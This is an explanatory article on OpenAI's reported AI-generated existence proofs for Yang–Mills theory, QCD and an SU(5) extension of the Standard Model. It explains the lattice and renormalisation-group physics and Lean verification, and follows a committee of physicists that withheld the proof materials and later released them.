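# OpenAI's Yang–Mills, QCD and Standard Model Proofs: How Physicists Withheld and Then Released Them

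## What would it mean to prove that Yang–Mills theory exists?

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI models had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and of what it called completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, did not include these proofs. OpenAI had given them to five theorists, the Shepherding Committee. On 25 November, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) released everything it still held, with a statement titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. By then it had checked the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no matter particles, but it marked the newly released material as unassessed.

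Physicists have calculated with Yang–Mills theory for half a century, and experiments agree with the results. In the mathematical sense, though, proving that the theory exists means constructing an object and proving that it has the properties physicists ascribe to the theory.

### Gauge groups and the action

Gauge symmetry is easiest to see in electromagnetism. The quantum state of an electron has a phase, which is an angle, at each point of space. Only differences between phases have measurable effects, so turning every phase by the same angle changes nothing. Gauge symmetry is the stronger requirement that nothing should change even if the angle of the turn varies from point to point. The electron alone doesn't meet this requirement, because its equation depends on the differences between phases at neighbouring points, and an uneven turn changes those differences. Adding a second field,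 the electromagnetic potential, restores the symmetry. The potential determines how to carry a phase from one point to the next, and it shifts to compensate for the turn. The turns of a phase form a group that mathematicians call U(1).

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills replaced U(1) with larger groups. If the matter field has two components at each point, the symmetry mixes them by a 2×2 matrix that preserves total probability and has determinant 1. These matrices form the group SU(2). Each matrix is specified by three numbers, so three compensating fields are needed to restore the symmetry. With three components the group is SU(3), whose matrices are specified by eight numbers, so eight fields are needed. In QCD the three components are the "colours" of a quark, and the particles of the eight fields are gluons.

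With matrices, order matters. Turning by 20 degrees and then by 30 has the same result as turning by 30 and then by 20, but two matrices usually give different results in different orders. The physical effect of this appears in the action, a number attached to each possible configuration of the fields, from which the rest of the theory follows. For a configuration A the Yang–Mills action is

S(A) = −(1/2g²) ∫ Σⱼₖ Tr(Fⱼₖ(x)²) d⁴x, with Fⱼₖ = ∂ⱼAₖ − ∂ₖAⱼ + [Aⱼ, Aₖ].

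Here x is a point in four-dimensional space, and j and k run over its four directions. Aⱼ(x) is a matrix (3×3 for SU(3)) that gives the rule for carrying the components a small step in direction j, and ∂ⱼ is the rate of change in that direction. The bracket [Aⱼ, Aₖ] is AⱼAₖ − AₖAⱼ, which is zero when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The field strength, or curvature, Fⱼₖ measures how much the components turn when carried around a tiny square in the j and k directions. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, Σ sums over all pairs of directions, and the integral sums over all points. The coupling g sets how strongly the fields act on one another. The matrices are skew-Hermitian, so their squares never have positive trace, and the minus sign keeps S from being negative. The formula follows *Yang-Mills for probabilists* (Chatterjee, 2018), except that the paper's g² is half the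 more usual g² used here.

For U(1) the bracket vanishes, F is linear in A, and the action contains only squares of the field, so waves pass through one another. For SU(2) and SU(3) the bracket survives, and squaring F produces products of three and four fields, so the fields interact even when no matter is present. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian popular account, contrasts two crossing beams of light with two streams of liquid that swirl when they meet. Gluons carry the charge that the strong force acts on, whereas photons have no electric charge.

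The choice of group largely determines which force the theory describes. Chatterjee lists U(1) for quantum electrodynamics, SU(3) for QCD and the product SU(3)×SU(2)×U(1) for the Standard Model. In that product, SU(3) describes the strong force, and SU(2)×U(1) describes the weak and electromagnetic forces together. QCD adds quarks to the SU(3) theory, while the Standard Model adds quarks, the electron and its relatives, and the Higgs field to the theory of the product group. In its *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the committee's host institute, the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, accordingly described pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of what OpenAI had announced.

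### Why successful calculations are not a definition

A quantum theory does not select one configuration of the fields. It averages over all of them. The averaging is tamest after a standard trick, which treats time as an imaginary number and so turns spacetime into ordinary four-dimensional space, called Euclidean. Each configuration then gets the weight e^(−S), and the average of any measurable quantity O is

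⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) dA,

where Z is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Read this way, Yang–Mills theory is a probability distribution over field configurations, in which rough configurations with a large action are unlikely.

The difficulty is defining dA, which is supposed to stand for a uniform measure over the field's values at all of the infinitely many points of space. Chatterjee remarks that any simple-minded definition of such a measure makes Z infinite, so dividing by Z does not give probabilities. Mathematicians have overcome the same obstacle for Brownian motion and for several field theories in two and three dimensions, but in 2018 Chatterjee still described Yang–Mills theories as largely intractable, to the point that nobody knew for certain which space of objects the distribution should be defined on.

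Physicists could still calculate without a proof. When the coupling is small, they expand in powers of g and keep the first few terms, which works very well for high-energy collisions but not for the proton. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist covered in Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), uses the proton's mass as an example. Most of it comes from the motion and interaction of the quarks and gluons inside, where the expansion is not a useful guide. For such quantities, physicists replace space with a grid of points and simulate the theory on a computer, which gives accurate masses for the proton and similar particles. But the grid spacing is always finite, so they run the simulation at several spacings and extrapolate to zero. This assumes that a limit exists, which nobody had proved.

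Few people tried to prove that Yang–Mills theory exists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a former physicist's blog post, gives a partly sociological explanation: most physicists did not know enough mathematics for the problem, most mathematicians did not know enough physics, and it looked too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. Nobody doubted that the theory was sound in the everyday sense.

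### The lattice and its two limits

The usual plan for a construction starts from the same grid that the simulations use. Kenneth Wilson proposed it in 1974. Take a box of side L, fill it with a lattice of points a distance a apart, and put a matrix U from the gauge group on each link between neighbouring points. The matrix does the job that A did, carrying the components from one point to the next, and crossing the link backwards applies its inverse. Multiplying the four matrices round an elementary square p gives a matrix Uₚ, the lattice version of curvature. If Uₚ is the identity matrix I, a trip round the square changes nothing. Wilson's action adds up the departures from that. For SU(3), in the usual normalisation,

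S = (β/3) Σₚ Re Tr(I − Uₚ), with β = 6/g²,

where Re takes the real part. Chatterjee works through the expansion for small a: for a smooth field each square contributes about −½a⁴ Tr(F²), so the sum over squares approaches the integral in the Yang–Mills action.

Everything here is well defined. A four-dimensional lattice with ten points along each side and opposite faces joined has 10,000 points and 40,000 links. Each link has an SU(3) matrix, which takes eight numbers to specify, so the average is an ordinary integral over 320,000 variables. Z is finite because the matrix entries are bounded. Halving the spacing in the same box gives sixteen times as many variables.

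To recover a theory in continuous, unbounded space, one first takes the continuum limit, sending a to zero with L fixed, and then the infinite-volume limit, sending L to infinity. (One can also take the infinite-volume limit on the lattice first, as Chatterjee does.) At both stages, one must show that averages of the chosen quantities converge to definite values. They might instead grow without bound, or keep moving among several values as the lattice gets finer. Even if they converge, the limit might be useless, such as a theory in which the fields no longer interact. According to Chatterjee, it was in general not known whether the infinite-volume limit on a lattice in more than two dimensions is unique when β is large, which is the range that matters. A compactness argument can sometimes show that a limit exists along some sequence of spacings without showing which limit it is. This is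 called weak existence, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, the prize's sponsor, has a separate rule for it.

The choice of which quantities to average also matters, because the matrix on a single link changes under a gauge transformation and so has no physical meaning alone. The trace of the product of the matrices around a closed path, called a Wilson loop, does not change. Physicists use the averages of long rectangular loops to calculate the energy needed to hold a quark and an antiquark apart.

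### A coupling that weakens at short distance

Taking the limit a → 0 requires changing the coupling g as the lattice spacing a shrinks. With a fixed β, and so a fixed g, correlations between distant parts of the lattice die away over a certain number of spacings, say ten. As a shrinks, the physical length of ten spacings shrinks too, and in the limit points any distance apart are uncorrelated. To keep the physical correlation length fixed, the number of spacings it spans must double each time a halves. The coupling is the only parameter available to adjust, so g becomes a function of a, and physicists say that the coupling runs.

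For pure SU(3) at leading order, the rule for one halving is

1/g²(a/2) = 1/g²(a) + (11/8π²) ln 2.

The added term is about 0.0966, so each halving of the lattice spacing raises 6/g² by about 0.58. Starting from g² = 1, where 6/g² is 6, one halving gives 6.58 and lowers g² to 0.91. After ten halvings, which make the lattice about a thousand times finer, 6/g² is 11.8 and g² is 0.51. After a hundred, 6/g² is 64 and g² is 0.09. The coupling goes to zero very slowly, because 6/g² grows only logarithmically as the spacing shrinks. David Gross, who chairs the committee, and Frank Wilczek discovered this weakening in 1973, as David Politzer did independently, and the three shared a Nobel Prize for it. The coupling also weakens in QCD, where each kind of quark lowers the 11 in the formula by 2/3, so the six known kinds reduce it to 7.

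The main reason for expecting a continuum limit is that on a very fine lattice the fields hardly interact from one link to the next. Expansions in g are reliable there, so one can hope to work out what each refinement does and correct for it by retuning the coupling. After k halvings of the lattice spacing, g² is roughly proportional to 1/k. If the tuning follows the first two terms in the change of 1/g², a constant and a term proportional to g², the remainder at each step is of order g⁴, or 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is finite, so the remainders from infinitely many refinements would add up to a finite change. The same argument is not available in electromagnetism, because the coupling there grows at short distances and refining the lattice pushes the theory towards the region where the expansion breaks down.

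The argument is heuristic, though. The average runs over every configuration, including jagged ones for which an expansion in small fields fails, and a proof has to show that these do not invalidate the result. Chatterjee wrote that physicists generally believed β grows logarithmically but that some doubted it, and he listed the question as an open mathematical problem. Weak coupling at short distance also does not help at long distance, where the coupling is strong and the proton gets its mass.

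### What the axioms require

If both limits exist, they give a collection of averages in Euclidean space, with no time, energy or quantum states. Mathematical physicists use two lists of axioms to specify what else they require.

The Wightman axioms describe the quantum theory in real spacetime. They require a space of states, including a vacuum, and fields that act on those states. The theory must respect the symmetries of special relativity, energy must never be negative, and measurements too far apart for light to connect them must not disturb each other. The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms are conditions on the Euclidean averages. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that any averages meeting these conditions determine a theory that satisfies the Wightman axioms. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, use a close variant due to James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, with five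 conditions: analyticity, regularity, Euclidean invariance, reflection positivity and ergodicity. Analyticity and regularity keep the averages mathematically well behaved. Euclidean invariance means that the averages stay the same when space is shifted or rotated, and ergodicity here amounts to having only one vacuum.

Reflection positivity is the condition that makes the result quantum mechanics. The plane where imaginary time is zero divides the four-dimensional space into an earlier and a later side. When any quantity built from the fields on the later side is multiplied by its mirror image on the earlier side, the average of the product must never be negative. In real time, this average is the squared length of the state that the quantity produces from the vacuum. Squared lengths are probabilities in quantum mechanics, so a negative average would mean a negative probability.

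The condition rules out formulas that look harmless. Suppose the correlation between a field's values at two times falls off as e^(−t²), where t is the time between them. Take the value at time 1 minus 0.368 times the value at time 0. The average of this quantity multiplied by its mirror image in time is 0.135 − 0.271 + 0.018, or about −0.12, so no quantum theory can have this correlation. If the correlation is e^(−t) instead, the last term is 0.135 and the total is zero, which is allowed.

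Wilson's lattice theory already has reflection positivity, and because this condition requires only that certain numbers are not negative, it still holds in the limit as the lattice spacing goes to zero. Rotational symmetry is harder to establish because a square lattice looks the same only after quarter-turns. A construction has to include a proof that the full symmetry returns in the limit.

The axioms also don't fully match gauge theory, because both lists describe fields with a value at each point, at least after smearing over a small region, while Wilson loops are defined on curves. Chatterjee, following the mathematical physicist Erhard Seiler, therefore poses the problem as constructing random functions of closed curves. Another option is to use local quantities that gauge transformations don't change, such as the trace of F². These choices lead to different theorems, each of which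 someone might call a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists.

### The Clay problem and the mass gap

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer to one version of the question. It is among the seven problems that the institute announced at the Collège de France in Paris on 24 May 2000, and the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems* contains the official descriptions. A solver must prove that, for every compact simple gauge group, a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on four-dimensional space and has a mass gap. According to the encyclopedia article *Yang–Mills existence and mass gap*, proving existence includes establishing axioms at least as strong as those of Wightman and of Osterwalder and Schrader.

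In the problem statement, "non-trivial" excludes a limit in which the fields no longer interact, and "on four-dimensional space" excludes a construction confined to a finite box. "Compact simple" covers SU(2), SU(3) and infinitely many other groups, so a proof for SU(3) alone would not solve the problem, but it leaves out U(1) and the product group of the Standard Model. The problem concerns only the pure theory, without quarks or a Higgs field, and OpenAI's announcement went beyond it in that respect.

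A mass gap is a strictly positive minimum energy for any state above the vacuum. Light has no mass gap, because a photon with a long enough wavelength can have arbitrarily little energy. The classical Yang–Mills equations also describe massless waves, but the quantum theory appears to contain only particles with mass, called glueballs, which are bound states of gluons. In Euclidean terms, a gap means that correlations fall off exponentially with distance, and a larger gap means a shorter correlation length. A finite lattice always has a gap. The hard part is proving that the gap stays above zero, in physical units, as the lattice spacing goes to zero and the box grows to infinite size. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues connect the gap with the short range of the strong force and the absence of free gluons in experiments.

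The 4 gravitons post notes that simulations leave little doubt that the mass gap exists, but OpenAI's proof concerns only the theory's existence. Antipov reported on 1 December 2026 that the mass gap remained unproved and the million-dollar prize unclaimed.

### What Lean checks

OpenAI's material included proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic from the definitions and earlier results. Passing this check is strong evidence that the reasoning in a long argument is valid, even if no human has read it closely. Lean itself can have bugs, and its developers had to deal with one in the summer of 2026, but an error in the reasoning is no longer the most likely problem with a proof that has passed the check.

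Lean cannot check whether the theorem means what its authors take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Two lines of code appear to express Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error does little harm, since no proof of a false statement will pass. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October, OpenAI separately released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

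A formal statement about a field theory can differ widely from its intended meaning. By the end of March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues had proved in Lean that the free field, which has no interactions, satisfies all five Glimm–Jaffe conditions. A formal theorem saying only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies these conditions would therefore already have a proof, and that proof would not involve Yang–Mills theory. The statement must also tie the theory to the Yang–Mills action, and people have to judge whether it does. They also have to judge whether a proof's assumptions, which Lean can list, are the right ones. The first version of the free-field code, for example, assumed three known theorems, which the group and other contributors later proved or avoided.

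Michael Douglas, the first author of that paper, later joined the committee, and much of its work was of this sort. In a statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November the committee wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

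## What did OpenAI hand over, and what was kept secret until when?

Almost nobody outside the committee could see the material it was checking. OpenAI had given the five theorists Lean code and a 1,147-page manuscript in which its models set out the proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Peter Woit, a longtime critic of string theory who works in Columbia University's mathematics department, looked through the collection once it was public. According to Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the manuscript covers pure Yang–Mills theory, an SU(3) theory with quarks (OpenAI's QCD), and a chiral gauge theory, whose forces act differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. The chiral theory's group is SU(5), which contains the Standard Model's three groups, and OpenAI called the theory a completion of the Standard Model.

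OpenAI kept the earliest of these proofs to itself for 47 days, from 9 September to 26 October. The committee then held the Lean code for pure Yang–Mills theory for about 16 more days, and everything else for 30.

### The 722 papers of 6 October

OpenAI had treated its mathematical results very differently. On 21 September it announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium problems, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The same day, nine mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), its members are unpaid, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, and it will advise any AI company that wants help releasing mathematical results.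 The group's immediate task was to advise OpenAI.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on GitHub. According to Woit, it had given a forthcoming version of its Astra model simple prompts on some 4,000 open problems. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) puts the number of results at 377, which suggests that many had more than one paper. AGMAI had instead asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice. AGMAI left mathematicians to judge how far OpenAI had followed it.

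Woit thought the release was a mess, with papers in long unsorted lists and some proofs that were wrong. Xena counted three retractions by 12 November, all of papers without Lean code and all because of a sign error. But anyone could start looking for errors on the day of the release.

That release, on 6 October, did not include the physics proofs, although OpenAI had already had the Yang–Mills proof for 27 days and the QCD proof for 18. OpenAI later said it had postponed publication until the Lean version was complete because the work was so long and complex. It had not held the mathematics to that standard, since more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code.

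### What OpenAI announced on 26 October

OpenAI announced three discoveries, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details and dates.

The mathematical result was a proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that extreme focusing of waves must be brief, so at a typical moment waves focus far less than in the worst case. The proof also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing. In computer science, OpenAI's system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that no algorithm can decide, in much less than exponential time, whether a logical formula has a solution. Hundreds of papers had derived results that depend on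 the hypothesis.

In physics, OpenAI claimed "a mathematically rigorous existence proof" of certain interacting quantum field theories in four dimensions with both gauge fields and fermions (the class of particles that includes quarks and electrons). It named two examples, QCD and "a unified completion of the Standard Model". It said the work included, as a subproblem, a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which it described as part of the Clay problem. OpenAI expected the result to start quantum field theory's transition into a rigorous field of mathematics.

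According to OpenAI, its models produced the natural-language proof for Yang–Mills theory on 9 September and the one for QCD on 18 September, and it finished the Lean formalisation of Yang–Mills theory on 16 October. It gave no date for the Standard Model proof or for a Lean version of anything beyond pure Yang–Mills theory. The Yang–Mills formalisation took 37 days, while those of the other two discoveries took a day each. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came on 16 October and its Lean version on 17 October, and the local smoothing proof came on 18 October and its Lean version on 19 October.

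The announcement contained no precise theorem for the physics. It did not identify the theory that was supposed to complete the Standard Model or explain what "existence" meant, so outsiders had to guess. Woit first suspected that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory only in a small box, until a commenter pointed out that the reference to the Clay problem implied infinite space. For the Standard Model, Woit's best guess in early November was an SU(5) theory, possibly without a Higgs field. That turned out to be right, but outsiders could not check it for about three more weeks.

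It is unclear how many people knew about the result before the announcement. KITP had hosted a week-long conference on AI and physics that ended on Friday 23 October, three days before the announcement. All six organisers were working for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists. Woit presumed that they knew of the proof and kept quiet, but gave no direct evidence.

### Three groups, three ways of releasing

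For each discovery, OpenAI asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise a group to study the result. According to *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* by the Chinese technology column 字母榜 (2026), they were to understand the proof, verify it, write an accessible explanation, check which earlier work it relied on, and decide how to make the material public. OpenAI said it did this because the AI-written texts were raw research data that a scientific community still had to turn into understanding.

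Choosing the shepherds gave some people a head start. Pearl quotes OpenAI's admission that the choice "creates asymmetry of information". The size of that asymmetry depended on what each group did with the proofs.

Little was kept secret about two of the three discoveries, because the AI-written proofs were to go on GitHub. The local smoothing material was to be posted there on the advice of the experts OpenAI had consulted. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was already there when OpenAI announced it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, two of the three people who first proposed the hypothesis, agreed to lead the study of its disproof with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter, quoted by 张, they wrote that nobody should treat their participation as certification. They wanted others to be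 able to reconstruct the result, challenge it and build on it, which requires access to the proof.

OpenAI announced that the physicists had decided "to hold off on releasing the AI-produced artifacts" and to write the work up themselves. Douglas and colleagues later accepted responsibility for this in their statement of 25 November, calling it "our decision to withhold the proof materials". They added that they had neither expected nor solicited OpenAI's claim. OpenAI could still have published the proofs itself at any point, since it had written them and nothing suggests that it gave up the right to do so.

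### The committee and its first statement

David Gross, the chair, is a permanent member of KITP. He turned to string theory after the work on the strong force that won him a Nobel Prize. Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, is a founder of constructive field theory, the attempt to build quantum field theories by rigorous proof. He and Edward Witten wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem. Michael Douglas is a string theorist who has moved towards machine learning and formal proof. Igor Klebanov, of Princeton, studies gauge theories and their relation to string theory, and Nikita Nekrasov, of Stony Brook, works on exact calculations in gauge theories with extra symmetry. All five know quantum field theory well, but only Jaffe built a career on the kind of proof OpenAI had sent them.

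Their first statement appeared on KITP's website between 26 October and 3 November, under the name "Yang-Mills Working Group". By then, AGMAI had called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material. The committee declined, saying that the proof might be wrong and that it was responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it.

The statement also contained a plan, which Woit summarised and partly quoted. The committee would check the definitions and the problem statement in the Lean code, then release the code. After that, it would work on "developing a deeper understanding" of the proof and on ways to use it in physics and mathematics, with help from others it planned to bring in. The plan gave no date for the manuscript.

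The committee disclosed very little about the mathematics. It credited ideas of the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban, and wrote that OpenAI had followed the theory "all the way to infinite distances" and proved that its continuum limit exists. The first claim ruled out a construction confined to a finite box. The committee noted that the mass gap remained open. Woit found no explanation of what the completion of the Standard Model was.

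### The statement of 3 November and the rules

In the committee's second statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that their check of the Lean proof was going well and that they hoped to release the code the following week. They promised to announce any release of AI-produced material a full day in advance. They did not mention QCD or the Standard Model.

A separate document of rules and procedures came with it. Under the rules, as Woit reported them, the code would be released after validation, but the manuscript would stay with the committee while its members worked through it, and they would later publish their own account of the proof. The rules also covered who should get credit, including for the understanding the group developed in the meantime.

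On 5 November, Lausson (2026) likewise reported in the French news article *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the next week and that the 1,147 pages would come later.

A computer can check the Lean code, but a person reading it will struggle to see why the argument works. A physicist could hope to learn that from the manuscript, despite its 1,147 pages. Releasing only the code would let outsiders confirm the theorem while the committee withheld the more readable explanation.

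### The Lean release of about 11 November

The committee released the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory on about 11 November, in the week it had promised. The exact date is uncertain, but that week began on 9 November, and *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news story about the proof, appeared on the 12th. The third of the committee's four statements came between 3 and 25 November, so it was probably either the notice issued the day before this release or the text published with it.

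The code came with two documents on the committee's check, a validation and an assessment. For pure Yang–Mills theory, outsiders could now read the exact theorem and run the checker themselves.

The rest stayed private:

- the 1,147-page manuscript, including its account of pure Yang–Mills theory;
- the QCD material;
- the material on the SU(5) theory;
- some supplementary material on pure Yang–Mills theory.

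Woit complained the next day that the committee had not even acknowledged that proofs about QCD and the Standard Model existed. That was slightly overstated, because KITP's summary of the first statement said the group's task was to interpret a result on both. But the committee had released nothing about either, and had announced no plan to do so.

Within hours of the release, according to Woit, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations like those in the manuscript from the code, and were publishing them. This made keeping the manuscript private less effective, but only for pure Yang–Mills theory. Nobody could reconstruct the QCD or SU(5) arguments, because no code for them was public.

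On 15 November OpenAI itself disclosed a little more in *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist and visiting scientist at the company. The post was about Craig's own work on the lattice, but near the end he described the withheld result. OpenAI had proved the existence of the simplest unified Yang–Mills theory that includes the Standard Model's gauge fields and fermions, starting from a particular lattice treatment of the fermions and taking the continuum limit. Woit thought this description more honest than "completion of the Standard Model". The post still didn't state the theorem, and readers had to take the result on trust for ten more days.

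### Woit's report that the proofs were still secret

In a post called "Getting Access", Woit wrote that the committee "is still keeping secret for their own use" the proofs about Yang–Mills theory, QCD and a completion of the Standard Model. The post's position on the blog puts it after the Lean release and before the release of 25 November, so it dates from between about 12 and 25 November. Most of the post is about hearsay that another group of physicists was seeking preferred access to AI models.

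The part about secrecy was largely accurate when Woit wrote it. The committee had released nothing on QCD or the SU(5) theory, and it confirmed in its statement of 25 November that it had still been holding material from OpenAI. But the sentence was too broad for pure Yang–Mills theory, where the manuscript was still private but the Lean proof had been public since about 11 November. Woit had written about that release in an earlier post.

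"For their own use" is a claim about motive, and the evidence for it is weaker. The committee said it was checking whether the proofs were correct and gave fair credit to earlier work. Woit inferred another purpose from the committee's plans, under which members would study the manuscript, develop uses for it and receive recognition for what they understood, all before other physicists could read it. The plans show that members would have had first use of the manuscript, but not that this was why the committee withheld it. The committee also did real checking, which led it to write the stronger tests for the Lean theorem.

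### The release of 25 November

On 25 November, 30 days after the announcement, the committee released all the OpenAI material it still had. In their fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues acknowledged "a good deal of controversy" over the decision to withhold it. They still thought a short, fixed delay for checking was justified, but had concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. Until physicists had discussed the question openly, preferably under a professional society, the committee would not delay release.

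The material went onto GitHub exactly as the committee had received it. The committee marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it knew of, and wrote that publication was not an endorsement. Woit also found preliminary assessments of the QCD and SU(5) material there and called them "highly incomplete". The QCD and Standard Model claims, the headline of OpenAI's announcement, therefore reached the public without a completed check.

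| Material | Finished, according to OpenAI | Received by the committee | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory | 16 October | By 26 October | About 11 November |
| Manuscript of 1,147 pages | Yang–Mills proof 9 September, QCD proof 18 September | By 26 October | 25 November |
| Other QCD material | No separate date | By 25 November | 25 November |
| Other SU(5) material | No date | By 25 November | 25 November |
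| Supplementary material on pure Yang–Mills theory | No date | By 25 November | 25 November |

OpenAI's announcement implies that the committee had the main documents by 26 October, possibly earlier. But Douglas and colleagues call the pure Yang–Mills proof OpenAI's "first" submission, so some of the other material may have reached them later. In that case, the committee held that material for less than 30 days.

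Woit's sentence was no longer accurate after 25 November. Woit reported the release in the post that introduced the three theories, and complained there about the month in which outsiders could not test OpenAI's claims and about what the documents turned out to contain.

The committee has also promised to publish anything further that OpenAI sends as it arrives, and it is still reviewing what it already has. It has received several submissions from other people working on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, who can post their own work whenever they like.

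## How does the proof construct pure Yang–Mills theory, and whose earlier work does it use?

OpenAI's proof for pure Yang–Mills theory builds in part on work that Tadeusz Balaban published in the 1980s. In its first statement, quoted by Woit, the committee counted Balaban's ideas "among the important elements" behind the proof, but that sentence doesn't specify which ideas or where the proof uses them. The committee's longer assessments may not help much, since Woit says they mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the prose.

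Balaban's papers explain the ideas behind the method, and any proof that starts from a lattice has to overcome the difficulties those papers address. But OpenAI's models may have replaced parts of the method, so their proof may differ from Balaban's argument in its details.

### Averaging in stages

Balaban starts from Wilson's lattice, where the number of variables to integrate over grows without bound as the spacing a shrinks. He does the integral in stages, starting with the variation over the shortest distances, a strategy physicists call the renormalisation group.

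Divide the lattice into blocks two points wide in each direction, and define a coarser lattice with one point per block. (Balaban used larger blocks, but two keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each link of the coarser lattice gets a matrix V, which is an average of the fine matrices nearby. Now integrate over all the fine configurations that have the same averages V. The result depends only on V, so it acts as a weight for the coarse configurations:

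e^(−S₁(V)) = ∫ δ(V − average of U) e^(−S(U)) dU.

The symbol δ restricts the integral to fine configurations whose average is V. Integrating e^(−S₁) over V gives the same total Z as before. A lattice with 16 points along each side has 262,144 links, and one such step reduces that number to 16,384. Each step doubles the spacing, so ten steps increase it from a thousandth of a unit to about one unit.

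This makes different lattice spacings comparable. However fine the original lattice is, enough steps lead to an action on the same unit lattice. One can then study the continuum limit by looking at how that final action changes when one starts from a finer lattice and takes more steps.

A toy example with two ordinary numbers, x and y, shows what happens to the action in one step. Let the action be (x² + y²)/2 + λ(x⁴ + y⁴), where λ is small. Write v for the average of x and y, and d for half their difference, so that x = v + d and y = v − d. The action becomes

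v² + d² + λ(2v⁴ + 12v²d² + 2d⁴).

Integrating over d with the weight e^(−d²) replaces d² by its average of 1/2 and d⁴ by its average of 3/4, to first order in λ. Up to a fixed constant, the new action for v is

v² + λ(2v⁴ + 6v² + 3/2).

With λ = 0.01, integrating over d raises the coefficient of v² from 1 to 1.06 and adds a constant, 0.015. At higher orders in λ, it also creates new terms, such as v⁶.

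The same three things happen in Yang–Mills theory. The added constant is an energy of empty space, which cancels on dividing by Z. The shift in an existing coefficient is the running of the coupling, and it matches the rule that each halving of the spacing adds about 0.0966 to 1/g². The new terms are more complicated expressions in the field strength. Most of them matter little, because a term with two extra derivatives shrinks by a factor of about four each time the spacing doubles.

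A term proportional to Tr(A²) would be more serious, because it would give the gluons a mass and grow from step to step. Gauge symmetry forbids this term as long as the averaging respects the symmetry. An ordinary average of matrices doesn't, and it may not even stay in the group. In SU(2), for example, the average of the identity I and −I is the zero matrix. Balaban instead compared products of matrices along different paths between the same two points. These products all change in the same way under a gauge transformation, and when they are close to one another, one can average the logarithms of their differences and convert the result back into a group matrix.

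### Small fields and large fields

The averaging works only when neighbouring matrices differ only slightly, because the logarithm of a matrix far from the identity is ambiguous. The expansion in powers of g has the same limitation. At every stage, Balaban therefore divides the lattice into small-field and large-field regions and treats them by different methods.

In a small-field region, every elementary square p has a matrix Uₚ close to the identity. Balaban first finds the configuration with the smallest action among all those that have the prescribed averages V. This serves as a smooth background, and the remaining variation around it is a small fluctuation. To leading order the fluctuation has a Gaussian distribution, the kind that mathematicians can integrate exactly. Fixing the averages over blocks has removed the long waves, so what is left is correlated only over short distances,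 with correlations that fall off exponentially over a few spacings. (One also has to fix the gauge inside the blocks, since otherwise the integral counts equivalent configurations many times.)

Balaban writes the new action as a sum of contributions, one for each connected group of blocks, and uses the short range of the correlations to show that a group's contribution shrinks exponentially with its size. The number of connected groups of n blocks containing a given block is at most Cⁿ for some constant C. If each group of n blocks contributes less than 1/(2C)ⁿ, all the groups containing that block together contribute less than 1, however large the lattice is. The estimate must hold at every step, and the number of steps grows as the lattice spacing shrinks, so Balaban needs constants that do not get worse from one step to the next. This is possible because the coupling weakens at short distance.

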